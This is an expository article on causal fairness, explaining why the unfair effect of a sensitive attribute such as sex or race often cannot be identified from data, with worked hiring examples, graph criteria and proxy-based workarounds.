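# Fair prediction when the unfair effect of a sensitive attribute cannot be identified from data

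## What is an unfair causal effect, and what does it take to compute one from data?

Causal fairness is a branch of statistics and machine learning that studies discrimination in terms of cause and effect. Lenders and employers use statistical models, fitted to records of past decisions, to predict who will repay a loan or do a job well. If some of those decisions were discriminatory, a model that reproduces the records will reproduce the discrimination. Researchers start from a sensitive attribute, a feature such as race or sex whose influence on an outcome may be discriminatory, and examine the routes by which it influences the outcome. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, proposed defining discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along routes that people judge unacceptable, and fitting predictors under the constraint that this effect be zero or close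 to it.

The proposal requires computing the effect from the available data. This is often impossible, for reasons that have little to do with the amount of data.

### Association and effect

Many common fairness measures only compare groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires a predictor to give favourable results at the same rate in every group. Such measures need no assumptions about causes, which is much of their appeal, but they can mislead. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the admission rates as 44% for men and 34% for women. Within individual departments the rates were about the same, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

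*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a version of the data in which the gap is 14 percentage points, and describes two admission processes that both produce it. In the first, being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by 20 points, applying there raises the chance of admission by 70 points, and the university ignores sex, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the second, the choice of department has no effect on admission, and the university adds 14 points to men's chance of admission. The gap alone therefore does not show whether the university ignores sex or favors men.

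A causal graph is a drawing of such a process. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly cause the second. In the Berkeley graph, arrows run from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. As Plečko and Bareinboim point out, an arrow allows for an effect of zero, so an analyst makes her real assumptions when she leaves arrows out.

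Researchers define causal effects using potential outcomes. Let A be the sensitive attribute and Y the outcome. The potential outcome Y(a) is the value Y would take for a person if A had the value a, regardless of their actual value of A. We can observe only one of a person's potential outcomes. If a woman applies and fails, we see her outcome as a woman but not what would have happened to her as a man. Averages of potential outcomes over the population can sometimes still be estimated from data. The average causal effect of A is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over the population.

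This quantity can differ from the plain difference between groups because of confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can create an association where there is no effect or hide a real effect. Nabi and Shpitser constructed a small example in which a confounder hides an effect. Some US states forbid employers to discriminate on past convictions, so the sensitive attribute A is a prior conviction, Y is being hired, and C is the applicant's sex, which affects both. Half the applicants are men.

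| Applicants | Share of that sex | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a conviction | 99% | 6% |
| Men without a conviction | 1% | 20% |
| Women with a conviction | 1% | 1% |
| Women without a conviction | 99% | 5% |

Within each sex, a conviction greatly reduces an applicant's chance of getting the job, but the overall hiring rates hide this effect. The employer hires 5.95% of all applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without one. The rate is higher for those with a conviction because almost all of them in this population are men, almost everyone without one is a woman, and the employer prefers men.

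Now suppose that someone handed out convictions by coin toss. The people with convictions would then be half men and half women, and their hiring rate would be 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035. For people without convictions it would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, more than three and a half times as high. This calculation is the adjustment formula:

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σ over c of P(Y = 1 | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c)

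The ordinary hiring rate among people with A = a uses the same hiring probabilities, but weights them by the mix of men and women in that group. The adjustment formula weights them by the mix in the whole population. Getting from the left side to the right takes two assumptions:

- **Consistency.** For a person whose attribute really is a, the observed outcome Y equals Y(a).
- **Conditional ignorability.** Among people with the same C, the attribute A is statistically independent of the potential outcomes. In practice this means that C contains every common cause of A and Y.

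The derivation starts by splitting the population by C. Within each group, ignorability implies that the average of Y(a) over everyone equals its average over the people who actually have A = a. For those people, consistency lets us replace Y(a) with the recorded Y.

Makhlouf and colleagues list a further condition called positivity, which requires each value of the attribute to have a nonzero probability among people with any given set of characteristics. The conviction example barely satisfies it. In a sample of a thousand women, about ten would have a conviction and probably none of the ten would get the job, so an estimate of their 1% chance of being hired would be mostly noise. The repair also depends on having recorded sex. If the common cause had been a hidden confounder, one that nobody measured, only the table of convictions and hirings would have been available.

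### Which part of the effect is unfair

Nabi and Shpitser regard confounding as less of a worry when the sensitive attribute is sex, since sex is in effect randomised at conception. Race is less clear-cut, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) counts birthplace as a confounder in an analysis of race and recidivism scores. But even a perfectly measured total effect may not be entirely unfair. Sex can influence hiring through qualifications that the job really needs, and most people would not call that part discrimination by the employer.

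A mediator, written M, is a variable that the sensitive attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. The idea of switching the attribute while leaving the mediators unchanged has a basis in American law. Cathy Carson, a white employee of Bethlehem Steel, lost her job to another white worker and sued for race discrimination. A federal appeals court ruled against her in 1996, but it did not treat the race of her replacement as decisive. According to the ruling, published by FindLaw as *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the central question is whether the employer would have done the same to an employee of a different race if "everything else had remained the same".

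Nabi and Shpitser, following an earlier discussion by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, turn this sentence into a formula. Let A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women. For a woman, a "different sex" means that the employer's decision Y responds to A = 1, while "everything else" means that her qualifications M stay as they are for A = 0. The result is a nested potential outcome, Y(1, M(0)), which is the outcome if A were 1 and M had the value it would have taken had A been 0. Researchers come close to producing this outcome when they send employers identical résumés under white-sounding and African-American-sounding names, which changes the signal of race but not the qualifications.

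Two effects follow from the nested outcome:

- The natural direct effect is E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]. It switches the attribute for the decision only.
- The natural indirect effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]. It then lets the mediators change as well.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the average causal effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a survey of Robins's work, traces the definition of the direct effect to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect. The word "natural" comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. Pearl also gave the effect a practical interpretation. With men as the baseline, the natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them.

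Often the single arrow from A to Y is not the only objectionable route. Nabi and Shpitser take the case of a construction firm, with two mediators: the number of children an applicant has, and the score on a strength test. They hold that neither sex itself nor the number of children should count in the decision, whereas a strength requirement is reasonable for this kind of work. What one wants to remove is then a path-specific effect, the change in the outcome when the attribute switches along chosen paths only. Write M for children and W for the test score, and suppose for simplicity that neither affects the other. The unfair effect is

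E[Y(1, M(1), W(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Here the decision and the number of children respond to A = 1, while the test score keeps the value it would have under A = 0. The natural direct effect is the special case in which the only chosen path is the arrow from A to Y.

Data cannot determine which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser call this a domain-specific issue, because a strength test that is fair for construction jobs would be hard to defend for accounting jobs. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, want policymakers, legal experts or the public to make the choice. US law supplies some of the categories. The doctrine of disparate treatment bars an employer from using the protected attribute in the decision. Under disparate impact, even a neutral-looking practice is suspect if it harms one group more, unless the employer can show that it serves a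 business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the direct path and disparate impact with the remaining paths.

In *PopResume*, an audit of AI hiring tools, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) had language models, some of which could read images, score 60,884 synthetic résumés built to match US population statistics. They separated the effect of sex or race through education and work experience, which they treated as business necessity, from the effect through names and home state, which they treated as illegitimate proxies. In 6 of 120 test cases, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and roughly cancelled, so an auditor who looked only at the total effect would have found nothing wrong.

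Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the attribute, which they attribute to the models inferring it from details such as names or education. An inference from a name should show up on the path through names. Some of it shows up as direct instead, probably because the researchers merged the values of some variables into broad categories for the estimation. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which mediators were recorded and in how much detail. Yu and colleagues say that their sorting of education and names into acceptable and unacceptable is a normative choice, and that other auditors might sort them differently.

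### Counterfactual fairness

Path-specific effects are averages over a population. A stricter and more personal standard comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a predictor counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have been the same had that person's sensitive attribute been different. Formally, write Ŷ for the prediction and X for the person's other features. The requirement is that

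P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a' of the attribute. Both sides describe the same people, those with features x and attribute a. On the right, their attribute changes to a', and so does every feature that it influences.

Checking this requires a full causal model, including the unmeasured background factors behind each variable. One first infers what those factors probably are for a person with these features, then changes A in the model and recomputes the features and the prediction.

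Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anybody else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge members of this group because its formula leaves out race. The insurer has to use race to set fair prices in this example. If all the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race is equivalent to a regression on aggressiveness, and its predictions are counterfactually fair.

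One simple way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the sensitive attribute A does not influence, directly or through other variables. In hiring, this would exclude a great deal, because an applicant's education and experience may depend to some extent on sex or race. The basic form of counterfactual fairness blocks every path from A, including those through qualifications, though Kusner and colleagues accept that some settings call for a path-specific version. Because it compares individuals, counterfactual fairness is also stricter than requiring an average effect of zero, which can occur even when switching the attribute would benefit some people and harm others.

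### From data to the effect

One can observe Y(1) for men, but one cannot observe the nested outcome Y(1, M(0)) for anyone, because it combines the outcome under one value of the attribute with the mediator under the other. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with pointing out that even an experiment would not help in general, because it would have to test the same people twice, once under each condition.

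Assumptions have to fill the gap. Let C now stand for all the background variables on record. Besides consistency, Nabi and Shpitser require that among people with the same C:

- no hidden common cause links A with M;
- no hidden common cause links A or M with Y;
- the potential outcome Y(a, m) is independent of M(a'), the value the mediator would take under the other value of the attribute.

The last of these relates what would happen to a person in one world to what would happen to the same person in another, so no experiment can test it directly. Analysts usually justify it by arguing from the causal graph that the mediator and the outcome share no unrecorded causes.

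Given the assumptions, each unobservable piece has an observable substitute. The average of Y(1, m) becomes the average outcome among people who actually have A = 1 and M = m. The distribution of M(0) becomes the distribution of M among people who actually have A = 0. Putting the pieces together gives the mediation formula for the natural direct effect:

Σ over m and c of { E[Y | A = 1, m, c] − E[Y | A = 0, m, c] } × P(m | A = 0, c) × P(c)

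The formula compares the two groups at each value of the mediator, then averages the differences over the mediator's distribution in the A = 0 group.

In a simple hiring example with no background variables, let A = 1 for men and 0 for women, M = 1 if the applicant holds a trade certificate, and Y = 1 if the applicant gets a job offer.

| | Women (A = 0) | Men (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a certificate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
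| Offer rate without a certificate | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Offer rate with a certificate | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Women's overall offer rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32, and men's is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the total effect is 0.16. The nested outcome combines men's offer rates with women's certificate rates, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42. The direct effect is 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10, and the indirect effect through the certificate is 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06. Someone who thinks the certificate is a fair requirement will put the firm's unfair effect at 0.10, while someone who thinks it is irrelevant to the work will put it at 0.16.

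The numbers are this simple because being male adds 0.1 to the offer rate with or without a certificate. Suppose instead that men with a certificate got offers at a rate of 0.8. The direct effect would rise to 0.18, the indirect effect to 0.10 and the total to 0.28. Pearl defines the indirect effect slightly differently, as E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)], which keeps the attribute at its baseline and changes only the mediator. This gives 0.06 in both the original and the altered table, so in the altered one the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total. The remaining 0.04 comes from the interaction between being male and having the certificate, which the first definition includes in the indirect effect and Pearl's does not.

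This calculation is valid only if its assumptions hold. Suppose some applicants have a relative in the trade, which helps them get both the certificate and an offer, but the files don't record this. Then the offer rates of people with and without certificates differ partly because of the relatives, and the figure of 0.10 may be too high or too low. An effect is called identified if the distribution of the observed data, together with the causal assumptions, determines its value. It is not identified if two causal models with the same graph can produce the same data distribution but imply different values for the effect. A larger sample doesn't help, because both models would fit it equally well. Hidden confounders, such as the relatives here, are the usual reason an effect is not identified, but Pearl gave an example of a path-specific effect that is not identified even without them.

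Prediction poses a separate problem, even when the unfair effect is identified. Nabi and Shpitser remove the effect by replacing the observed distribution with a "fair world" distribution that stays as close to it as possible. The resulting predictor describes the fair world, but the people it has to score come from what Nabi and colleagues call the "unfair world". Suppose that fewer women hold the trade certificate because the training course used to turn them away, so the path through the certificate counts as unfair too. A woman who now applies without a certificate might or might not have had one in a fair world, and her application doesn't contain enough information to tell.

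## Why can data fail to determine the unfair effect?

The simplest case in which data fail to determine the effect has only two variables. Suppose A and Y each take the values 0 and 1 and always agree: half the people have A = 0 and Y = 0, and the other half have A = 1 and Y = 1. An employer who looks only at A and sets Y = A would produce these records. A hidden coin flip for each person could also produce them, if heads gave A = 1 and Y = 1, tails gave A = 0 and Y = 0, and A had no influence on Y. Under the employer model, everyone has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, so the average causal effect is 1. Under the hidden-coin model, changing A doesn't change Y, so the effect is 0.

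Measuring every common cause would determine the average effect, but not what would happen to individuals. Let A be a fair coin flip and let U be another fair coin flip, hidden and independent of A. In the no-effect model, Y = U. In the reversal model, Y = U when A = 0 and Y = 1 − U when A = 1. Both models make all four combinations of A and Y equally common and give an average effect of 0, so even a randomised experiment on A could not distinguish them. But switching A changes no one's outcome in the no-effect model, while in the reversal model it changes everyone's, and every rejected applicant (Y = 0) with A = 0 would have got the job with A = 1.

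With more variables, whether data can determine the unfair effect depends on the shape of the causal graph. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists three shapes that can prevent this, called the bow, kite and w graphs. A related pattern, the recanting district, arises when a hidden cause links a mediator to the outcome.

### The bow graph

A bow graph has an arrow from A to Y and a hidden common cause of the two. The employer and hidden-coin models both fit it, since an arrow allows for an effect of zero. Splitting the population by people's actual attribute shows what is missing:

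P(Y(1) = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) × P(A = 1) + P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0) × P(A = 0)

The data supply everything needed to compute P(Y(1) = 1) except P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0), the chance that people with A = 0 would have had the good outcome with A = 1. Without confounding, an analyst could use the rate among people who have A = 1. With a hidden common cause, that rate may be wrong because the two groups differ in more than A. The missing term is 1 in the employer model and 0 in the hidden-coin model, so P(Y(1) = 1) is 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

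The hiring example with prior convictions becomes a bow if nobody recorded the applicants' sex. Plečko and Bareinboim consider this the hardest kind of confounding. The total, direct and indirect effects all become unidentifiable, and describing the other variables in finer detail does not change that. Wu and colleagues note that the bow is the smallest member of a family of graphs called hedges, and that any hedge makes the causal effect unidentifiable.

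### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects cannot be identified from data even when every common cause is measured. Researchers make this precise with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term that stands for everything else that influences it. If there are no hidden confounders, the error terms are independent of one another. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) makes this assumption and shows where it is not enough to identify the effect.

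Take the firm that hires people with a trade certificate, M, and add work experience, L. The certificate influences the hiring decision in two ways: the firm looks at it, and it helps people to get experience. Suppose a court rules that the firm may count experience, however people came by it, but may not count the certificate itself, because the training course used to turn women away. The path A → M → Y is then unfair and the path A → M → L → Y is fair. With women as A = 0, the unfair effect is

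E[Y(0, M(1), L(0, M(0)))] − E[Y(0)]

The employer sees the certificate that the applicant would have had as a man, together with the experience that she would have gained with her certificate record as a woman. M has to respond to A = 1 and A = 0 at once. A variable in this position is a recanting witness. It "testifies" to one value of A on one path and takes the testimony back on the other. With independent errors, the first average in the formula equals

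Σ over m, m′ and l of E[Y | A = 0, m, l] × P(l | A = 0, m′) × P(M(1) = m, M(0) = m′)

The data supply the first two factors. The third is the joint distribution of the certificate a person would have as a man and the one they would have as a woman, and nobody ever observes both.

The unfair effect can depend heavily on whether M follows the no-effect model from above or the reversal model, even though the two produce exactly the same records. Suppose half of the men and half of the women hold the certificate. Of the people with one, 80% get experience, against 20% of those without. The firm hires exactly the people who have both, regardless of sex. Under the no-effect model, everyone's certificate would be the same under either sex. The nested outcome then has an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is also the ordinary hiring rate, and the unfair effect is 0. Under the reversal model, everyone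 who would hold the certificate as a man would lack it as a woman. Their chance of experience is then only 20%, so the nested average is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the unfair effect is −0.3.

Wu and colleagues call this shape the kite graph. The general rule comes from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) sets it out. A recanting witness is a variable with an arrow from A that lies on both a chosen path to Y and an unchosen one. If there are no hidden variables and the errors are independent, a path-specific effect is identified if and only if it has no recanting witness.

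Whether people can measure the effect therefore depends on how they sort the paths. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) works through a graph with two mediators, one of which affects the other. In the hiring example, the four paths would be A → Y, A → M → Y, A → M → L → Y and A → L → Y. Switching them one at a time from one value of A to the other takes five nested outcomes. All are identified except the middle one, where M has switched on its way to Y but not on its way to L. As a result, the separate effects of A → M → Y and A → M → L → Y cannot be identified, but their sum can. A court that judged both uses of the certificate alike would need only the sum.

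The effect along A → L → Y alone is also identifiable, because M can keep a single value throughout. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) study how to recover effects of this kind when there are also hidden variables.

### The recanting district

Hidden confounding of the mediator and the outcome is probably a more common worry in hiring. In the earlier example, having a relative in the trade was a confounder of this kind. The outcome needed for the natural direct effect is

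E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ over m of P(Y(1, m) = 1, M(0) = m)

for an outcome that is 0 or 1. If M and Y have no hidden common cause, each term splits into P(Y(1, m) = 1) × P(M(0) = m), and the data supply both parts. The relative prevents the split. It also makes P(Y(1, m) = 1) unavailable, because M and Y now form a bow of their own.

Suppose that no woman holds the certificate and no woman gets a job. Half the men hold it, and exactly these men get jobs. One explanation is that the firm hires men if they hold the certificate and rejects them otherwise. Then Y(1, M(0)) is 0 for everyone, so the direct effect is 0 and the certificate accounts for the whole difference of 0.5 between the sexes. Another explanation is that half of all people have a relative in the trade, and men with such a relative always get certificates. The firm hires these men because of the relative and ignores the certificate.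 Taking the certificate away would then change nothing, so the direct effect is 0.5. If the certificate is a fair requirement, the unfair effect is 0 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second. The mediation formula gives 0 in both cases.

*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) gives a rule that covers this case. A district is a set of variables linked to each other, directly or in a chain, by hidden common causes. It is recanting if one arrow from A into it lies on a chosen path and another lies on a path that was not chosen. Here the district contains M and Y, and it is recanting because the direct effect includes the arrow from A to Y but not the arrow from A to M. A recanting witness is the special case in which a single arrow from A lies on both a chosen path and one that was not chosen.

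Adding the mediator to a regression, a common remedy, can introduce bias. Shpitser compares the situation to a hallway light with a switch at each end, either of which turns it on. Alice sees the light come on, knows that she did not touch her switch, and concludes that Uma, at the other end, used hers. The switches are independent, but once Alice knows the light is on, her own switch is evidence about Uma's. Similarly, if being male and having a relative in the trade each make a certificate more likely, then among certificate holders, women will have such relatives more often than men. If relatives also help with getting the job, the regression will show a direct effect of sex even if the employer ignores sex.

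Plečko and Bareinboim checked the other places where a hidden common cause could be. They start from the standard fairness model, which has an attribute A, background variables C, mediators M and an outcome Y. This model already allows a hidden common cause of A and C. The table lists the consequences of adding another.

| Added hidden common cause of | Effects lost | Would a more detailed graph help? |
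|---|---|---|
| A and Y | Total, direct and indirect | No |
| A and M | Total, direct and indirect | Perhaps, by splitting up M |
| M and Y | Direct and indirect | Perhaps, by splitting up M |
| C and Y | Total, direct and indirect | Perhaps, by splitting up C |
| C and M | Total, direct and indirect | Perhaps, by splitting up C and M |

Splitting can help because M and C usually each contain several variables, and the hidden cause may affect only some of them. When splitting does not help, the data may still limit the effect to a range. Nabi and Shpitser object to ad hoc repairs when the discriminatory effect is not identified. They write that removing it is then "not solvable without more assumptions", and they would rather have no method today than one that leaves the discrimination in place.

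### The w graph

Counterfactual fairness is defined for a person with particular features. It can be impossible to check from data even when the causal graph has no hidden confounders and the choice of unfair paths does not itself prevent identification.

Suppose a computer program scores applicants, and a woman applies without a certificate. An auditor has the program and can run it on any input. To find out whether her score would have been the same had she been a man, he also needs to know what her application would then have contained. With Ŷ for the prediction and C for background variables, the probability that he wants is

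P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0, c, M = m) = Σ over m′ of P(M(1) = m′ | A = 0, c, M = m) × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, c, m′)

The program supplies the last factor. The factor before it links the certificate she has to the one she would have had as a man, and it again depends on the joint distribution of M(0) and M(1). In a graph, each value of A points to its own version of M, and the two versions share an error term, so the graph is shaped like a w.

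In the earlier hiring table, 40% of women and 60% of men held the certificate. Based on these figures, the share of women without a certificate who would have had one as men could be anywhere from a third to all of them. If the program accepts exactly the applicants with certificates, then the chance that a woman without one would have been accepted as a man could also be anywhere from one third to 1.

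Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, turned this into a criterion for graphs with independent errors. The counterfactual quantity is unidentified exactly when the features it conditions on, called the person's profile, include a variable that A affects and that in turn affects the prediction. If the profile contains only background variables, the problematic factor becomes P(M = m′ | A = 1, c), which can be estimated from the data.

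The criterion needs care when A affects variables that the program does not use. These variables cause no problem in the graph that Wu, Zhang and Wu work through, because none of them depends on a mediator. But if the profile left out the certificate and included membership of a guild that admits only certificate holders, membership would show that a person holds the certificate, and the effect would again depend on the joint distribution.

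Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness conditions on all of a person's features, so it applies to any program that uses a feature influenced by A. Plečko and Bareinboim reach a similar result in their Proposition 4. When there is at least one mediator between A and Y, the total effect of A for a single individual is not identified, even if the errors are independent and the causal graph is fully known. The average of this effect among people with the same attribute and the same mediator values is not identified either.

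Their example concerns salaries at a start-up, with A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men. In one model, performance is W = −A + U and salary is Y = A + W + V, where U and V are independent standard normal errors. Men perform one unit worse and are paid one unit extra for being men, so switching A changes nobody's salary. In the alternative model, the error in performance changes sign for men, with W = −A + U for women and W = −A − U for men. The normal distribution is symmetric around zero, so the data have the same distribution under both models. But switching A from 0 to 1 now changes a person's salary by −2U. A woman with U = 1 would earn two units less as a man, and a woman with U = −1 would earn two units more. The same data therefore fit both a model in which salaries are counterfactually fair and one in which they are counterfactually unfair to almost everyone.

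An analyst can still estimate more than the average effect across the population. Plečko and Bareinboim show that, under their standard fairness model, effects within a group defined by A or by background variables are identified. In another of their start-up examples, the average direct effect of sex on hiring is zero. But among the women who apply, being male would raise the chance of a job by 3.6 percentage points, and among younger applicants by 20 points. The firm's preference is reversed for older applicants, so the effects cancel out in the average. Effects within a group defined by a mediator or by the outcome are generally not identified.

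### Independent errors and the cross-world dispute

These results rely heavily on independent error terms. In the graph with one mediator, M(0) depends on the error of M, and Y(1, m) depends on the error of Y. If the errors are independent, so are M(0) and Y(1, m), and the mediation formula follows. Researchers call the independence of M(0) and Y(1, m) the cross-world assumption, because the two variables belong to worlds with different values of A.

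In an artificial example, let V and W be independent hidden coin flips. V determines whether a person would have a certificate as a woman, and W determines whether the same person would have one as a man. The firm hires no women. It hires a man if he has a certificate and his V is heads, or if he has no certificate and his V is tails. Half of the men with certificates get jobs, and so do half of the men without them. An experimenter who could assign both sex and certificates at random would find the same hiring rates and no sign of confounding. The mediation formula gives a direct effect of 0.5.

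The true direct effect is 1. If a man had the certificate he would have had as a woman, it would always match his V, and the firm would always hire him. If the firm's rule used a fresh coin flip in place of V, every observation and every experiment on A and M would give the same results, but the true direct effect would be 0.5.

V affects the certificate only when A = 0 and the hiring decision only when A = 1, so it never confounds the two in any observable world. For those who follow Pearl, V is a common cause of M and Y, and assuming independent errors rules out anything like it. Robins and his collaborators have preferred a weaker reading of causal graphs, which assumes independence only within a single world. On that reading, the natural direct effect is not identified even in the graph with one mediator and no hidden confounders. The disagreement is about whether to rely on an assumption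 that no experiment on A and M could refute. It is hard to think of a realistic factor in hiring that behaves like V, but an analyst has to use knowledge of how hiring works to justify leaving it out.

Nabi and Shpitser mention a way to make the nested outcome more concrete. Smoking exposes people to smoke and nicotine. If only smoke affects a mediator such as lung cancer, and only nicotine affects the outcome directly, then a nicotine patch produces the nested outcome in an ordinary experiment. The experiments with different names on identical résumés rest on the same idea. This approach works only if the attribute divides into parts that act separately.

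### Selection into the data

Errors that are independent in the general population may be dependent in a dataset. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that this undermines much of the work on causal fairness. Almost all the models they found in that literature assume independent errors and a sensitive attribute A that shares no causes with other variables. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that the features people would have under a given value of A are independent of their actual value of A.

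Kusner and colleagues used data on law students to predict first-year grades from college grades, an admission test, race and sex. For sex, ignorability means that the men in the data, had they been born female, would have looked like the women in the data. Fawkes and colleagues apply this assumption to the 1950s, when most of the men who went to college would probably not have gone had they been women, and so would have no college grades. They also consider a disability that halves the time a person can study. An applicant who reaches law school despite it is likely to be exceptional, and without the disability would have done far better than most. But a model that assumes ignorability replaces this applicant with an average applicant who has no disability.

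For sex, ignorability is more plausible in the general population, but the way people are selected into the dataset can break it. Let S = 1 for people in the dataset. If both sex and a person's potential features influence S, then restricting to people with S = 1 makes sex and the potential features dependent, just as Alice's switch became evidence about Uma's. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of the usual kind can reproduce the true counterfactuals only if ignorability still holds among the selected people. That requires a dataset without selection, selection that does not depend on sex and features in this way, or an exact cancellation, which there is no reason to expect.

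The condition has a consequence that one can check. For a woman with features x, it requires that

P(selected, had she been a man) = P(selected | x, woman) × P(selected | man) / P(selected | woman)

The left side is a probability, so the right side cannot exceed 1. Fawkes and colleagues apply this check to Adult, a dataset drawn from US census records that researchers often use to test fair predictors of income. Women entered it at about 0.48 times the rate of men. Selection followed fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than 100 dollars a year, so a woman in the census who met them was certain to be included. Her probability of selection as a man would have to be 1 / 0.48, or about 2.1, which is impossible. Therefore, no model with independent errors and an unconfounded attribute can have the right counterfactuals for these data. A dataset that passes the check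 may still violate the condition.

Nabi and Shpitser used the Adult census dataset in their experiments, as did Silvia Chiappa in a 2019 paper on path-specific counterfactual fairness. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that both analyses lack the conditions that guarantee identification of their path-specific effects. Without those conditions, we lose the argument for believing that the published estimates measure the intended effects, though we don't know whether the estimates are wrong or by how much. More census records selected by the same rules would not restore that argument.

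One possible reply is to restrict the question to people who would have been in the dataset under either sex, but nobody can tell who these people are. Another is to imagine that an applicant's sex changes at the moment of application. This question is coherent, but college grades and test scores come before the application, so they should stay the same, and the analyst only needs to flip A in the predictor's input. Fawkes and colleagues show that without such a reinterpretation, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to one of the usual models is sure to satisfy demographic parity in the selected data, but may have no causal fairness property.

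They leave race out of the formal argument because they would not assume ignorability for it even in the whole population. In the United States, the race a child is born into is correlated with family education, wealth and neighbourhood, which affect almost every later outcome. Adding the parents' race to the graph moves the same correlations back one generation.

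## Which workarounds avoid computing the unidentified effect?

An analyst who cannot compute the unfair effect can look for more data, limit a different effect that includes it, or build a predictor that ignores the suspect information. Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the hidden confounder if possible, and otherwise limiting a larger effect that the data identify. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2017), Zhang, Wu and Wu delete arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes identified. Kusner and colleagues constrain the prediction instead, so their methods can produce a fair predictor without measuring past discrimination.

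### Measuring the hidden confounder

Recording the hidden common cause solves the problem if that cause was the only obstacle. Nabi and Shpitser add that a reliable proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one, would also work. The proxy has to be very reliable, as an example shows.

Suppose half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants have a relative in the trade. No woman holds the trade certificate, because the training course doesn't admit women. Among men, 80% of those with a relative in the trade hold it, as do 20% of those without. The firm ignores both sex and certificates when hiring, so the true direct effect of sex is zero. It hires 80% of the applicants who have a relative in the trade and 20% of the rest, which amounts to half the women and half the men.

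If nobody recorded who has a relative, the mediation formula compares women with men who lack a certificate. Only a fifth of those men have a relative, so the firm hires 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them, against 50% of the women. The formula gives a direct effect of −0.18, as though the firm discriminated against men. When this information is recorded, an analyst can compare women and men who have a relative, and separately those who have none. The hiring rates match within each group, so the estimate is zero.

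Suppose the application form instead records whether anyone in the trade recommended the applicant, and the answer correctly indicates whether the applicant has such a relative 90% of the time, with random errors. Adjusting for the answer gives −0.08 and removes only about half of the error.

Even a perfect record is not enough without some overlap. If every man with a relative has a certificate and no other man does, nobody can tell from the data which of the two the firm rewards.

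Proximal causal inference is a family of methods that use two imperfect proxies to correct for each other's errors. According to *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024), the simplest version comes from Kuroki and Pearl and assumes a linear model with one hidden confounder U. Let β be the effect of the certificate M on hiring Y, let γ be the effect of U on Y, and let Z and R be the proxies. Then

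cov(M, Y) = β var(M) + γ cov(M, U)

cov(Z, Y) = β cov(M, Z) + γ cov(Z, U)

The terms with U are unknown. But if R is related to M and Z only through U, then cov(M, U) / cov(Z, U) equals cov(M, R) / cov(Z, R), which the data supply. Eliminating U gives

β = [cov(M, Y) cov(Z, R) − cov(Z, Y) cov(M, R)] / [var(M) cov(Z, R) − cov(M, Z) cov(M, R)]

In a linear model, the direct effect of sex is its total effect minus β times the effect of sex on the certificate.

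Z could be whether the applicant's surname is in the guild's register, and R whether the applicant grew up in guild housing. The surname must not influence the firm except through the certificate, and neither the certificate nor the surname may influence the housing. As the same paper points out, whether each proxy is valid depends on the other. If the guild gave out housing by surname, the pair would be invalid even though each is a good sign of having a relative.

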